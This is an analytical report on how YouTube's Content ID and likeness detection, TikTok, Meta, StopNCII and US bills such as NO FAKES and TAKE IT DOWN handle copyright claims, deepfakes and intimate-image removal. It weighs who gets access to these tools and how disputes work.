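The claims that rights-holders gave up after a dispute make up 0.35% of all claims. This would be the error rate if every uploader who received a wrong claim had disputed it and every abandoned claim had been wrong, but neither is likely. If half of the wrongly claimed uploaders objected, about 17 million claims were wrong, or 0.7%. If one in ten objected, 87 million were wrong, or 3.5%. These estimates may be too high, because a label may drop a valid claim when the video is trivial or miss the 30-day deadline. Keller counted at least 2.2 million unjustified actions from the disputes that uploaders won in the first half of 2021, but some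 of those claims may have been justified.

Uploaders have reasons not to dispute a claim. Someone who has posted a hit song usually knows the claim is right. Someone who earns nothing from YouTube loses nothing when a label takes the advertising income, even if the label has no right to it. People who make their living on the site do lose money, but they have more to fear from a dispute that ends in a strike.

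EFF built its white paper around interviews with three such creators. Harry Brewis, a video essayist, uploaded a two-and-a-half-hour review of an animated series in 20-minute pieces to check it for claims, and every piece passed. The complete video then drew claims, and each new edit drew different ones. Brewis spent an extra week and a half on the video and paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips, which he cut to five seconds or less. He said he had never let a dispute go far because his livelihood was at stake. The music reviewer Todd Nathanson lets record companies take the advertising income from all his reviews and lives on payments from his viewers.

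Even specialists can find the Content ID dispute process hard to judge. New York University's law school posted a video of a panel in which experts played songs to explain how courts compare them, and Content ID claimed the video. The lawyers were sure their use was legal but couldn't work out whether they might lose their channel if a dispute failed. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

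EFF campaigns against automatic copyright filters and chose interviewees with long experience of the system, so their fears may not be typical. But according to YouTube's own data, most uploaders give up when a rights-holder rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, rights-holders rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders dropped 94% of them without appealing. Of the appeals, 54% succeeded, and in 2025, 75% of those who challenged a rejection succeeded. People who persist probably have better cases than those who stop, so it would be wrong to assume that half of the abandoned disputes were justified. But if even a tenth were, about 132,000 valid disputes failed in six months.

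Few claims reach the last stages. Rights-holders upheld their claims in about 82,000 appeals in that half-year, and in 84% of these the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Of the billion claims that began the process, only 2,996 ended in a counter-notice from the uploader. When YouTube published its first copyright figures in 2021, EFF said that creators avoid disputes because these can lead to removal requests, which lead to strikes, and strikes can make them lose the audience they depend on. YouTube had cited the low dispute rate as evidence that errors are rare.

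Dispute rates are also hard to compare between tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rights-holders obtained through the web form in 2025, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. But people have more reason to fight a removal, which takes the whole video offline and puts a strike on the channel, whereas most Content ID claims only redirect income. Within Content ID, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Human claimants may make more mistakes, or they may handle the less clear-cut cases that software leaves to them.

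### Whether open access breeds abuse

YouTube defends restricting Content ID by arguing that abuse grows when a tool is open to everyone. In 2025, its reviewers classed more than 6% of removal requests made through its public form as likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate across its other copyright removal tools.

However, the tenfold gap compares the public form with the Copyright Match Tool and the Enterprise Webform, not with Content ID. YouTube uses the term "removal request" only for tools other than Content ID and counts Content ID claims separately. In the second half of 2023, reviewers found abuse in 6.17% of requests through the public form, 0.96% through the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% through the Enterprise Webform. These rates exclude any abuse the reviewers missed.

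More than three million channels had access to the Copyright Match Tool, and anyone could qualify with a single valid removal request, yet its abuse rate was less than a sixth of the open form's. A light entry requirement may be enough to keep out most impostors, or channel owners may behave better because they have something to lose. The figures support having some access rule, but they don't show that it has to be as strict as Content ID's.

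YouTube's better argument is that a false claim can do more damage through Content ID. A false notice usually removes one video or a handful, while a single bad reference file can block thousands or take their income until someone objects. A dishonest claimant could also make money from Content ID, which the other tools don't allow.

In October 2026 Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-made loop videos, claimed to own the musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company dropped the claim within minutes when the news site 404 Media asked about it. The strike suggests that the company filed a removal request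 rather than a Content ID claim. If the company had had a reference file in Content ID, it might also have claimed other people's recordings of the song.

Restricting access to Content ID doesn't prevent mistaken claims. In YouTube's own example, a news channel submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file and ended up claiming the videos of everyone else who had used it, including NASA. The channel already had access and seems to have made an honest mistake. YouTube has a team that uses software to look for such files. If the partner doesn't respond to a warning, YouTube deletes the file and releases all the claims that came from it.

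Fraudsters have also gained access to Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reported that US prosecutors charged two men in 2021 with taking millions of dollars in advertising income by posing as rights-holders. Both later pleaded guilty. Their company, MediaMuv, had worked through a firm that managed Content ID claims for its clients. Independent musicians get into the system by the same indirect route, which let the two men in without YouTube vetting them itself.

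Bechtold and colleagues suggest that the problem is wider than one case. In their test, Content ID claimed 45% of the videos that it should have left alone, and they blame copyright trolls, who claim rights that they don't have. This doesn't mean that 45% of all claims on YouTube are wrong, because the figure depends on which recordings the researchers uploaded. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short list of partners keeps false claims out. Uploaders have to catch many of these claims themselves, and many uploaders are afraid to dispute them.

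The evidence therefore favours strict control over who can block videos or collect income automatically, and close checks on reference files, including those of existing partners. It gives much less support for restricting who can search for matches. YouTube could show more owners where their work appears and still require a person to approve each removal, as the Copyright Match Tool already does. Keller welcomed human approval as a protection for uploaders and asked why companies with Content ID should be able to skip it.

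### *Schneider v. YouTube*

In 2020, the Grammy-winning composer Maria Schneider sued YouTube to widen access to Content ID. She described a two-tier system in which powerful copyright owners had automatic protection and everyone else had to search for copies by hand. She argued that whenever YouTube removed a pirated copy, someone could upload it again and the owner had to start over. She wanted to represent other owners in a class action and claimed that YouTube's refusal to share the tool made it liable for the infringements. She also accused YouTube of removing the data in files that identifies a work's owner.

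Schneider's co-plaintiff, Pirate Monitor, soon damaged the case. The British Virgin Islands company held rights to foreign films and complained that YouTube had denied it Content ID and limited the number of takedown notices it could send each day. YouTube countersued, alleging that Pirate Monitor and its agents had uploaded clips of the films themselves and then demanded their removal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts* (May 2023), evidence indicated that the company might have done this with thousands of videos. If so, it had faked the sort of record that YouTube looks for in Content ID applicants. Pirate Monitor permanently withdrew all its claims. YouTube later dropped its fraud and contract counterclaims but kept the one over false notices, according to TorrentFreak's *What Remains of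 Content ID Lawsuit Seems Unlikely to Change YouTube* (2023).

Uniglobe Entertainment, which claimed rights to films, and AST Publishing, which claimed rights to audiobooks, joined Schneider as plaintiffs. YouTube's main defence against Schneider was that it already had a licence for her music, through a firm that had taken over duties from her publisher. It produced emails to show that she knew about the licence and that the firm monitored her works with Content ID. Schneider said nobody had told her about the licence. If YouTube was right, she had already had Content ID protection through the firm. Judge James Donato left that dispute to a jury. He threw out her claims over 121 videos because she had known about them for more than a year before she sued, which exceeded the limit in YouTube's terms of service.

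The outcome depended on whether Schneider and the two companies could sue on behalf of other owners. They proposed to prove every owner's claim with the notices that had led YouTube to remove videos. Donato rejected this on 22 May 2023 because a removal shows only that someone alleged infringement. YouTube mainly checks whether a notice is complete, largely using software, and its staff consulted lawyers about fair use only some 50 to 100 times a month. Each owner would have had to prove ownership and the absence of a licence separately, so Donato found a class action unsuitable. The plaintiffs' own notices illustrated the difficulty, since those for AST Publishing's works didn't mention AST Publishing.

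The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners' Demands for Content ID Access*, asked how YouTube could be expected to know who controlled Schneider's rights if she couldn't work it out herself. This is a fair warning about how much checking a larger Content ID would need. But YouTube already has the same problem with its current partners, who can claim thousands of videos based on their own statements about ownership.

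*Long-running YouTube Content ID lawsuit collapses following class action decision* (Cooke, 2023) reports that the federal appeals court declined Schneider's request to step in. That left a trial over a small sample of her works, due to start on Monday 12 June 2023. *YouTube resolves composer's copyright lawsuit one day before trial* (Brittain, 2023) reports that she and YouTube agreed the day before to end the case in a way that barred her from filing it again. Each side paid its own costs, and the jury never heard the claim that YouTube had to share Content ID with ordinary owners.

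## Likeness detection for faces and voices

YouTube's likeness detection is based on Content ID but searches for people instead of copyrighted works. The company developed it with a Hollywood talent agency, tested it with celebrities and top creators, and opened it to all adult creators in May 2026, though not in every country. TikTok and Meta still reserve similar tools for public figures.

### From selfie to removal request

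To enrol, a channel's owner or manager agrees to biometric processing, photographs a government ID and records a short selfie video. The name on the ID has to match the one on their Google payment profile. The identity check can take five days, and YouTube says it prevents fraudulent use. YouTube then uses the selfie and images of the person's face from their own videos to make a face template, which *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a mathematical representation of the face. YouTube keeps the template, the selfie video and the person's legal name for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes them if the person turns the service off.

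The software searches each new upload once for enrolled faces and, unlike Content ID, does not search older videos. If a fake of the teacher appears on Monday, the teacher applies on Tuesday and YouTube approves the application on Saturday, the tool can find copies uploaded from then on, but not the original or copies posted before then. Likeness detection therefore works best for people who expect fakes and enrol beforehand, which an actor's agent will probably arrange but few teachers would think to do.

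YouTube puts possible matches in a review list, which the person can filter by views or channel size. For each video, they can request removal, send a copyright request if it reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. The list can include genuine clips, such as excerpts from the person's own videos on other channels. YouTube won't remove those on privacy grounds.

The removal request is a privacy complaint, and YouTube decides whether to grant it. Its reviewers may see a frame from the selfie video to help them recognise the person. According to BetaNews' *YouTube may deem AI-generated content to be a privacy violation*, they consider whether the content is realistic, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, whether viewers could identify the person, and whether the video has value as parody, satire or public interest. A disclosed video can still be removed,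 because Google says that an AI label doesn't give the uploader permission to use another person's likeness.

People who haven't enrolled can file the same complaint. When YouTube introduced the procedure in 2024, the uploader had 48 hours to act on a complaint before YouTube began its review, according to Neowin's *You can now ask YouTube to remove AI-generated content*. So enrolment adds a search but no new right to removal. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice-president of creator products, similarly said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that the technology scales up protection that creators already had.

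Complaints normally have to come from the person shown. PPC Land points out that YouTube rejects complaints filed for coworkers or employees, so a school can't complain on behalf of its teacher. Legal representatives can complain for their clients, which helps people who have agents and lawyers. YouTube also makes exceptions for children and vulnerable people.

### Claims that block a video

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video for all viewers. The claim starts with a complaint from the person shown or their representative, unlike an automatic Content ID claim. YouTube emails the uploader, who can accept the claim or dispute it on one of four grounds.

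| Ground for dispute | What the uploader has to argue |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented permission to use their face or voice |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The video uses the likeness for comedy, criticism or news |
| Not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The video doesn't show the person or contain their voice |

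An uploader can easily prove consent with a signed release, but proving that a recording is genuine is harder. A politician could claim that real but embarrassing footage of them is a deepfake, and the uploader would have to persuade YouTube that it isn't. The wording may also cause trouble for honest uploaders, since a news channel that trims or captions a genuine clip has edited it.

Likeness claims don't put strikes on a channel, so an uploader risks less by disputing one than by contesting a Content ID claim through every stage. They also don't redirect advertising income to the claimant, which removes the motive that drew fraudsters to Content ID. But creators can still lose income while a video is blocked, and Social Media Today notes that the claims give them one more thing to manage.

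Rijo reports that YouTube hasn't said how long dispute reviews take, whether a person does each one, or how many disputes succeed. In November 2025, creators complained that YouTube was rejecting other kinds of appeals within minutes. Review times matter most during election campaigns, when a satirical or genuine video restored a week late may no longer serve its purpose.

Likeness claims also reveal the claimant's identity to the uploader. The details page shows who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. When YouTube handles a removal request as an ordinary privacy complaint, it doesn't give the uploader the complainant's name. This difference matters little to an actor, but a teacher whose stalker posted the fake may prefer the older privacy complaint process.

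### Singing and speaking voices

Face matching can't find a cloned voice laid over unrelated pictures. In September 2026 YouTube promised to add speaking-voice detection later that year to make matches more accurate (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) also describes the voice check as an additional layer. If the voice check only supports face matching, the tool will still miss a fake recording of the teacher shouting a racist insult, played over a photograph of the school. The teacher could report that video by hand but would have to find it first.

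On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a stand-alone tool for artists and their representatives that scans the site for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the song online, Diab (2026) writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Waleed Diab heads YouTube's business with record companies, which he calls one of YouTube's biggest partners, and the announcement includes praise from a Universal Music executive.

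Unlike Content ID partners, artists can't yet earn money from the matches. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Diab said control had to come first and might lead to "future opportunities". YouTube has been considering letting people earn money from videos that use their faces. If it does, people without access to the tool will miss out on income as well as protection, and false claims will become more tempting.

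### The order of admission

YouTube began developing its likeness detection tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many of the best-known actors and athletes in the United States. YouTube announced the partnership that December and gave other groups access over the next 17 months.

| Date | Who gained access | Reason or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (planned) | Award-winning actors and top NBA and NFL athletes | Testing under the agreement with CAA |
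| April 2025 | Star creators such as MrBeast and Marques Brownlee | Testing by creators whom YouTube named |
| October 2025 | Members of the YouTube Partner Program, in stages | Creators with the most immediate need went first |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists | YouTube saw a particularly high risk of AI impersonation in civic life |
| April 2026 | Entertainers, talent agencies and management companies | Entertainers didn't need a YouTube channel |
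| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 or over, over several weeks | New and long-standing creators were to get the same protection |

YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to entertainers as a group late in the rollout, but CAA's celebrity clients were due to test it more than a year earlier. The dates of the early tests are uncertain, because press accounts place the creator pilot anywhere from 2024 to March 2025.

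YouTube gave some Partner Program members access before others, starting with those it said "may have the most immediate use for the tool" (MacRumors, 2025). All members were due to have access by January 2026. A creator with a few hundred subscribers had to wait until May, even if their likeness was already being misused.

The terms still favour entertainers. They can use the tool without a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), while other people have to own or manage one. This is a small obstacle, since opening a channel is free and YouTube hardly tests who counts as a creator, as Android Authority reports. But someone who never posts videos has little reason to look for a protective tool in software for video makers.

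### What is known about its use

YouTube doesn't seem to have published how many people have enrolled in likeness detection, how many matches it finds or how many removal requests succeed, though it releases detailed counts for its copyright tools. It wouldn't name the participants in the March 2026 pilot or say whether President Trump was among them, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*.

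The only indication of how many videos are removed comes from Hanif, who said in March that creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few and that most of what the tool found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". This fits star creators, who get free advertising from fans' clips, but it shows little about people without a business that a fake could help. Requests might also be low because the review list includes genuine clips or because creators gave up on complaints, but nobody outside YouTube can tell without figures.

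In January 2026, PPC Land documented deepfakes on YouTube that used a financial creator's likeness to promote scams, and found that YouTube was slow to remove them.

### TikTok and Meta

TikTok announced the worldwide launch of its likeness detection tool on 20 November 2026. Priyadarshini (2026) had reported in July, in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, that the company was testing it. The tool lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent. TikTok is introducing it gradually and presents it as protection for the 2027 elections in countries such as Italy, France and Greece, according to *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by CP24. The news agency disclosed that TikTok pays it to check facts in several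 countries. The story includes no follower threshold and no figures for enrolments or removals.

A rule based on follower numbers measures how much attention an account gets on TikTok, which can be a poor guide to the harm a fake would do. A candidate for a town council may have 200 followers and still lose an election because of a fake video. TikTok may admit that candidate as a politician, but it has no such category for teachers.

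Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses face matching mainly to protect viewers. In October 2024 it announced a test against "celeb-bait", adverts that use a famous person's image to draw people into a scam. When Meta's software flags an advert as a possible scam and detects a public figure in it, it compares the face with the person's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta judges the advert to be a scam, it blocks the advert. Meta said it would delete the facial data immediately after each comparison. It planned to enrol about 50,000 public figures at first, notify them and let them opt out.

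Meta can block fakes of the people it has enrolled without waiting for them to review a queue, possibly before anyone pays the scammer. YouTube's software finds the fakes, but the person shown decides whether to act on each one and may not check the list for a week. Meta's approach makes more sense for investment scams, because most of the victims are viewers, who can't control when a celebrity files a complaint.

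The restriction to famous faces is also easier to defend here, because fraudsters who want strangers to trust an investment use faces those strangers recognise. Matching against public figures therefore covers much of the problem, but it wouldn't help a local doctor whose face appears in adverts for fake medicine, unless Meta counted the doctor as a public figure.

### People who remain outside

Nobody under 18 can enrol in YouTube's tool, so children can't ask to be warned about fakes of themselves. The software still scans their faces, because it has to check every face in a new video to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it discards the data at once if a face matches nobody enrolled. A parent can file a privacy complaint about a fake, but the family has to find it first. YouTube could let parents enrol their children, but it would then hold face templates of minors, and a parent could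 use the service to monitor which videos a teenager appears in.

Adults without a government ID can't pass the identity check. People whose ID and payment profile show different names can't pass either, unless they correct one of them. Creators who work under a pseudonym have to give YouTube their legal name, which it also uses to fill in removal requests. For some of them, such as critics of an authoritarian government, sharing that name may be a bigger risk than a deepfake.

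YouTube says the tool isn't available in some countries, but doesn't list them on its help page. Laws on biometric data may explain some of the gaps. Meta's celebrity test initially left out the European Union, Britain, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, where the company lacked regulatory clearance.

People who refuse to provide a face scan can use only the complaint form. YouTube says it doesn't use enrolment data to train Google's generative AI models without consent, and it asks separately for permission to use the face templates to improve likeness detection. Refusing to enrol doesn't prevent scanning, because the software examines every face in a video before discarding those of people who haven't enrolled.

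Opening the tool to every adult also does nothing about fakes on other sites or in the group chats where many sexual fakes spread.

### What agencies can obtain

Talent agencies, unlike individuals, could give YouTube famous test subjects, detailed feedback and the consent of many clients at once. CAA helped develop the tool, and UTA, WME and Untitled Management also helped YouTube adapt it for entertainers. These companies represent people who bring viewers and advertisers to the platform, so YouTube had a commercial reason to satisfy them first, as it did with film and music companies when it built Content ID.

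Their clients can also pay companies such as Loti and Vermillio to search the internet for unauthorised uses of their face or voice and seek their removal. WME announced a partnership with Vermillio in January 2024. These services can search many sites, while YouTube's tool covers only YouTube. An actor who has both an agency and a monitoring firm depends much less on any platform's access rule than the teacher does.

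OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 shows how quickly organised complaints can change a product. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025 with an app that let users insert themselves into AI videos. Living people had to opt in by recording their face and voice through a feature called "cameo", but OpenAI expected owners of copyrighted characters to opt out. On 3 October, as users filled the app with familiar characters, chief executive Sam Altman promised rights-holders more control, closer to the opt-in system for people.

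The protection for living people also failed when users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. Cranston took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for the videos and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

Dead people couldn't opt in, but the app allowed depictions of historical figures. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI paused depictions of him. It also said that a historical figure's representatives or estate could ask it to exclude that person.

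OpenAI's consent rule for living people applied to the teacher as well as to famous people from Sora's first day, and better safeguards against unauthorised likenesses may have helped ordinary users too. But famous people had more help when the safeguards failed. Cranston had a union and two agencies to negotiate for him, and the company answered within three weeks of the launch. An unknown person whose face got past the safeguards would have had to use the report form. The same gap exists for the dead, since few families have an estate with staff and lawyers.

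### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), a bill in the US Congress, would give everyone, famous or not, a right over AI versions of their voice and appearance. It would allow lawsuits against people who distribute unauthorised digital replicas and against platforms that knowingly host them. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026) defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness.

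The procedure would resemble the one for copyright notices, but the person shown would send the notice. The uploader could send a counter-notice arguing that the removal was a mistake, that the person gave permission or that one of the bill's exceptions applies. If the complainant didn't sue within 14 days, the platform would restore the material (Holland & Knight, 2026). An uploader who knowingly filed a false counter-notice would owe $25,000 or the actual damages plus fees, whichever is greater. Earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

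The teacher would gain an important right because the notice, unlike a copyright notice, wouldn't depend on who took the photograph. But if the uploader sends a counter-notice, the teacher has two weeks to find a lawyer and start a lawsuit, while the actor's agency already has lawyers. Keeping a disputed fake offline would therefore depend on money, even though both have the same right.

A late amendment adds another difference by limiting liability when a replica happens to resemble someone who isn't famous, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This is reasonable because an invented face will always look like somebody, and a film-maker can't check it against every private person. But a teacher may have to show that the resemblance isn't a coincidence, while few people would doubt this if the face were a film star's.

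The bill's definition of a digital fingerprint covers an identifier so specific to one piece of material that it effectively can't match another. Like hashes, such fingerprints can't identify new fakes, so finding those would still require likeness detection or someone happening to see them.

The bill's supporters include YouTube, TikTok and SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter has more than 16,000 signatures. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* calls the bill a blueprint for other countries. Platforms may sincerely want a single national rule, and the bill would override future state laws on replicas. Complying would also cost YouTube less than it would cost a small competitor, because YouTube already has matching software and a team to review complaints.

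The main objection to the bill concerns speech. Platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorised replicas could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that these penalties would push platforms to remove lawful content and that the counter-notice procedure is unworkable. EFF takes a similar view. Trendacosta (2026) writes in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

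The exceptions for news, parody, criticism and documentaries partly answer this objection, because they protect uploaders who know the law and are prepared to send a counter-notice. But the record of copyright notices suggests that many people with a good case won't send one, especially if a mistake might bring a $25,000 penalty. The penalty applies only to knowingly false statements, but a frightened uploader may not rely on that.

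The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although several senators of both parties wanted changes to protect free speech. On 30 September Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it in the Senate by Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's main advocates, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). As of mid-November it had not become law.

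### The case for starting with public figures

Public figures face a special risk on public video sites because fraudsters use their faces to exploit viewers' trust, and one convincing fake of a candidate can mislead many voters. Removing such a video protects the audience as well as the person shown. On this argument, a platform that can at first offer likeness detection to only a few thousand people prevents more harm by choosing well-known ones.

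A small first group also makes mistakes easier to contain. An impostor who enrolled with someone else's face could learn where that person appears on YouTube and try to have those videos removed. The identity check guards against this, and YouTube says it requires one because of the risk of abuse. But an applicant's fame adds little to the check. YouTube now accepts unknown creators with the same kind of ID and selfie video, which suggests that it could have accepted some ordinary volunteers much earlier.

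The burden of wider access depends on who has to review the matches. Suppose people upload 20 million videos a day to YouTube with one face in each, and the software confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons. An enrolled person would then get a false match about every 50 days, whether 1,000 or 10 million people had enrolled. YouTube's total would rise from 20 false matches a day to 200,000, but the enrolled people would dismiss most of them. These figures are invented and leave out lookalikes, who would cause more errors, but they suggest that accuracy alone is a weak reason to limit enrollment. Computing costs and the staff needed for removal requests are better reasons, and they justify a gradual expansion more than a permanent rule based on fame.

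Testing with celebrities also produces the wrong lessons for everyone else. Star creators told YouTube that most fakes were harmless, and agencies helped it serve clients whose staff can watch a review list. People with no public profile would probably have pointed out different problems, such as having to own a channel or having their name shown on a claim. No published evidence shows that YouTube tested the tool with such people before May 2026.

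The most useful change for ordinary people would be a search of existing videos when they enrol. Celebrities can assume that fakes will come, but most other people learn of the danger from a video that is already online. Content ID rechecks old uploads, so the obstacle is probably cost, or reluctance to run face searches across YouTube's whole archive, rather than a lack of technology. Even a search of the previous 30 days would catch many of the fakes that lead people to enrol.

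## Sexual deepfakes and the tools open to ordinary victims

Victims of sexual deepfakes can get help without fame, a copyright or a YouTube channel. Two free services help platforms block copies of intimate images that victims register, one for adults and one for people under 18, who can't use likeness detection. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But victims still have to find the images themselves, and these tools don't stop anyone from making new ones.

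### Registering an image

StopNCII.org, the service for adults, asks victims to select the picture or video on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes a hash and sends only that to StopNCII, so nobody there sees the image. Member platforms check uploads against the hashes. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, a match doesn't automatically lead to removal, because the platform considers whether the image breaks its own rules. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for nude or sexual images of people under 18. They can use it without giving a name. The service predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act and is separate from it.

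A useful hash has to stay nearly the same when the file changes slightly. For still images, software can shrink the picture, measure its broad pattern of light and dark, and turn the result into a string of, say, 256 ones and zeros. Saving the picture at lower quality might change ten of these digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. A platform that accepts up to 30 differences would catch the lower-quality copy and almost never flag an unrelated picture. Heavy cropping or mirroring can change many more digits, so someone who knows how matching works can often get around it.

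Joining StopNCII or NCMEC's service is voluntary, and a site that makes its money from stolen or faked nudes has no reason to join either. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X all use StopNCII, according to *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), which examined how seven large platforms handle reports of intimate images. Crockett has worked as a consultant for StopNCII. The seventh, Google Search, agreed to use the hashes later than much of the industry, according to O'Brien's *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery*. StopNCII reviews every company that applies, and its web pages *Programme Partners* and *Approved Participants* distinguish full members, which help to expand the scheme, from companies that only use the hashes. NCMEC's service started in 2023 with Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, Pornhub and the social app Yubo.

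StopNCII had collected one million hashes by its third anniversary, 130% more than a year earlier, according to *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* from SWGfL, the British charity that runs the service. The total reached two million by the end of 2025, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures count images, and one victim may register dozens. They don't show how many uploads the platforms blocked.

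Hashing works best for someone who has the file and knows that another person might post it. A woman whose former partner threatens to publish her photos can register them before he does, and member platforms can then check for them. Deepfake victims often don't have the file. If a classmate shares a fake of a pupil in a group chat with disappearing messages, the pupil may know about it only from friends, and getting a copy would mean asking someone to send a sexual image of a child. The classmate can also get around the hash by making another fake, and Harlan and colleagues warn that abusers can do this quickly once they notice that the victim is getting images removed.

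### The audit of X

If hashing doesn't catch an image, the victim has to report it, and the result can depend on which form they choose. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues tested this on X by posting AI-made nudes and reporting them under two policies (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024).

The researchers generated five topless pictures, each of a different white woman who appeared to be in her twenties or thirties. They used face search and reverse image search to check that none of the faces belonged to a real person. Ten new accounts on X each posted all five pictures with hashtags such as #porn, for a total of 50 posts. Between 10 and 19 days later, the researchers posed as the women pictured and reported each post separately, citing copyright infringement for five accounts and non-consensual nudity for the other five. They then checked for 21 days whether X removed the posts.

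| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Effect on the accounts that posted | X temporarily suspended all five | None |
| Special requirements | Street address, link to the original, legal statement | Official ID |

The difference was large, but the sample was smaller than it looks because X processed the copyright reports in batches. It removed all five copies of a picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals were more like five decisions. If the choice of form had made no difference, and five of ten cases had succeeded, all five would have been copyright cases only about once in 250 tries. The result for nudity reports is less certain. If X also treated those as five cases, a process that removed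 pictures a third of the time would still have removed none of them about one time in eight.

The researchers attribute the gap to the law, since X risks liability if it ignores copyright notices but at the time risked little by ignoring its own nudity policy. This is probably right, but the two sets of reports differed in other ways. The copyright reports went in about a week later and contained much more legal language, which the researchers added after X rejected a shorter version in a trial run. The nudity form also required an official ID, and the paper doesn't explain how its fictional women met that requirement. If X ignored the reports because it couldn't verify the senders, a real victim with a passport might have done better, though X never replied to ask for anything.

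X removed all 25 posts in response to the copyright reports, even though the researchers probably didn't own the rights they claimed, since US law generally gives no copyright in purely AI-made images. The same lack of checks would have helped a fraudster. X also emailed each suspended account the full report, including the sender's details, which in a real case could tell an abuser where the victim lives.

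The audit covers one company in 2024, and its posts averaged eight views each, so it can't show how X would treat an image that thousands of people were sharing. It also doesn't show that copyright notices work well elsewhere. The study by Li and colleagues, which Qiwei also led, found them much less effective against the sites that host intimate images. In a trial run for the audit, X removed the copy that the researchers had reported but left identical ones online.

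Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since the law changed. The paper was due to appear at a computing conference in October 2026, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, but its data are two years old. X has since added an option for requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A new audit could test whether it works better than the old nudity form.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

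Qiwei and colleagues called for a federal law on intimate images, and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025. President Trump signed it in May. The Act immediately made it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

The person shown in an image, or someone they authorise, can request its removal. They sign the request, identify the image and where it is, briefly state their good-faith belief that it was published without the consent of the person shown, and give contact details. The Act applies to websites and apps that mainly host their users' content and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images.

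| | Copyright notice | TAKE IT DOWN request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or someone they authorise |
| Deadline for the platform | "Promptly" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | Only those listed | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Uploader's formal reply | Counter-notice | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false request | Damages and legal fees | None in the Act |
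| Who acts against a platform that ignores it | The copyright owner, who can sue | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency |

The Act gives the teacher and the actor the same right. It also removes an obstacle in the platforms' rules. Harlan and colleagues found that the wording of Meta's, X's and Snapchat's policies suggested that a nude image counted as abuse only if someone had posted it for revenge or harassment. X's policy referred to pictures "taken" without consent, which does not clearly describe a deepfake.

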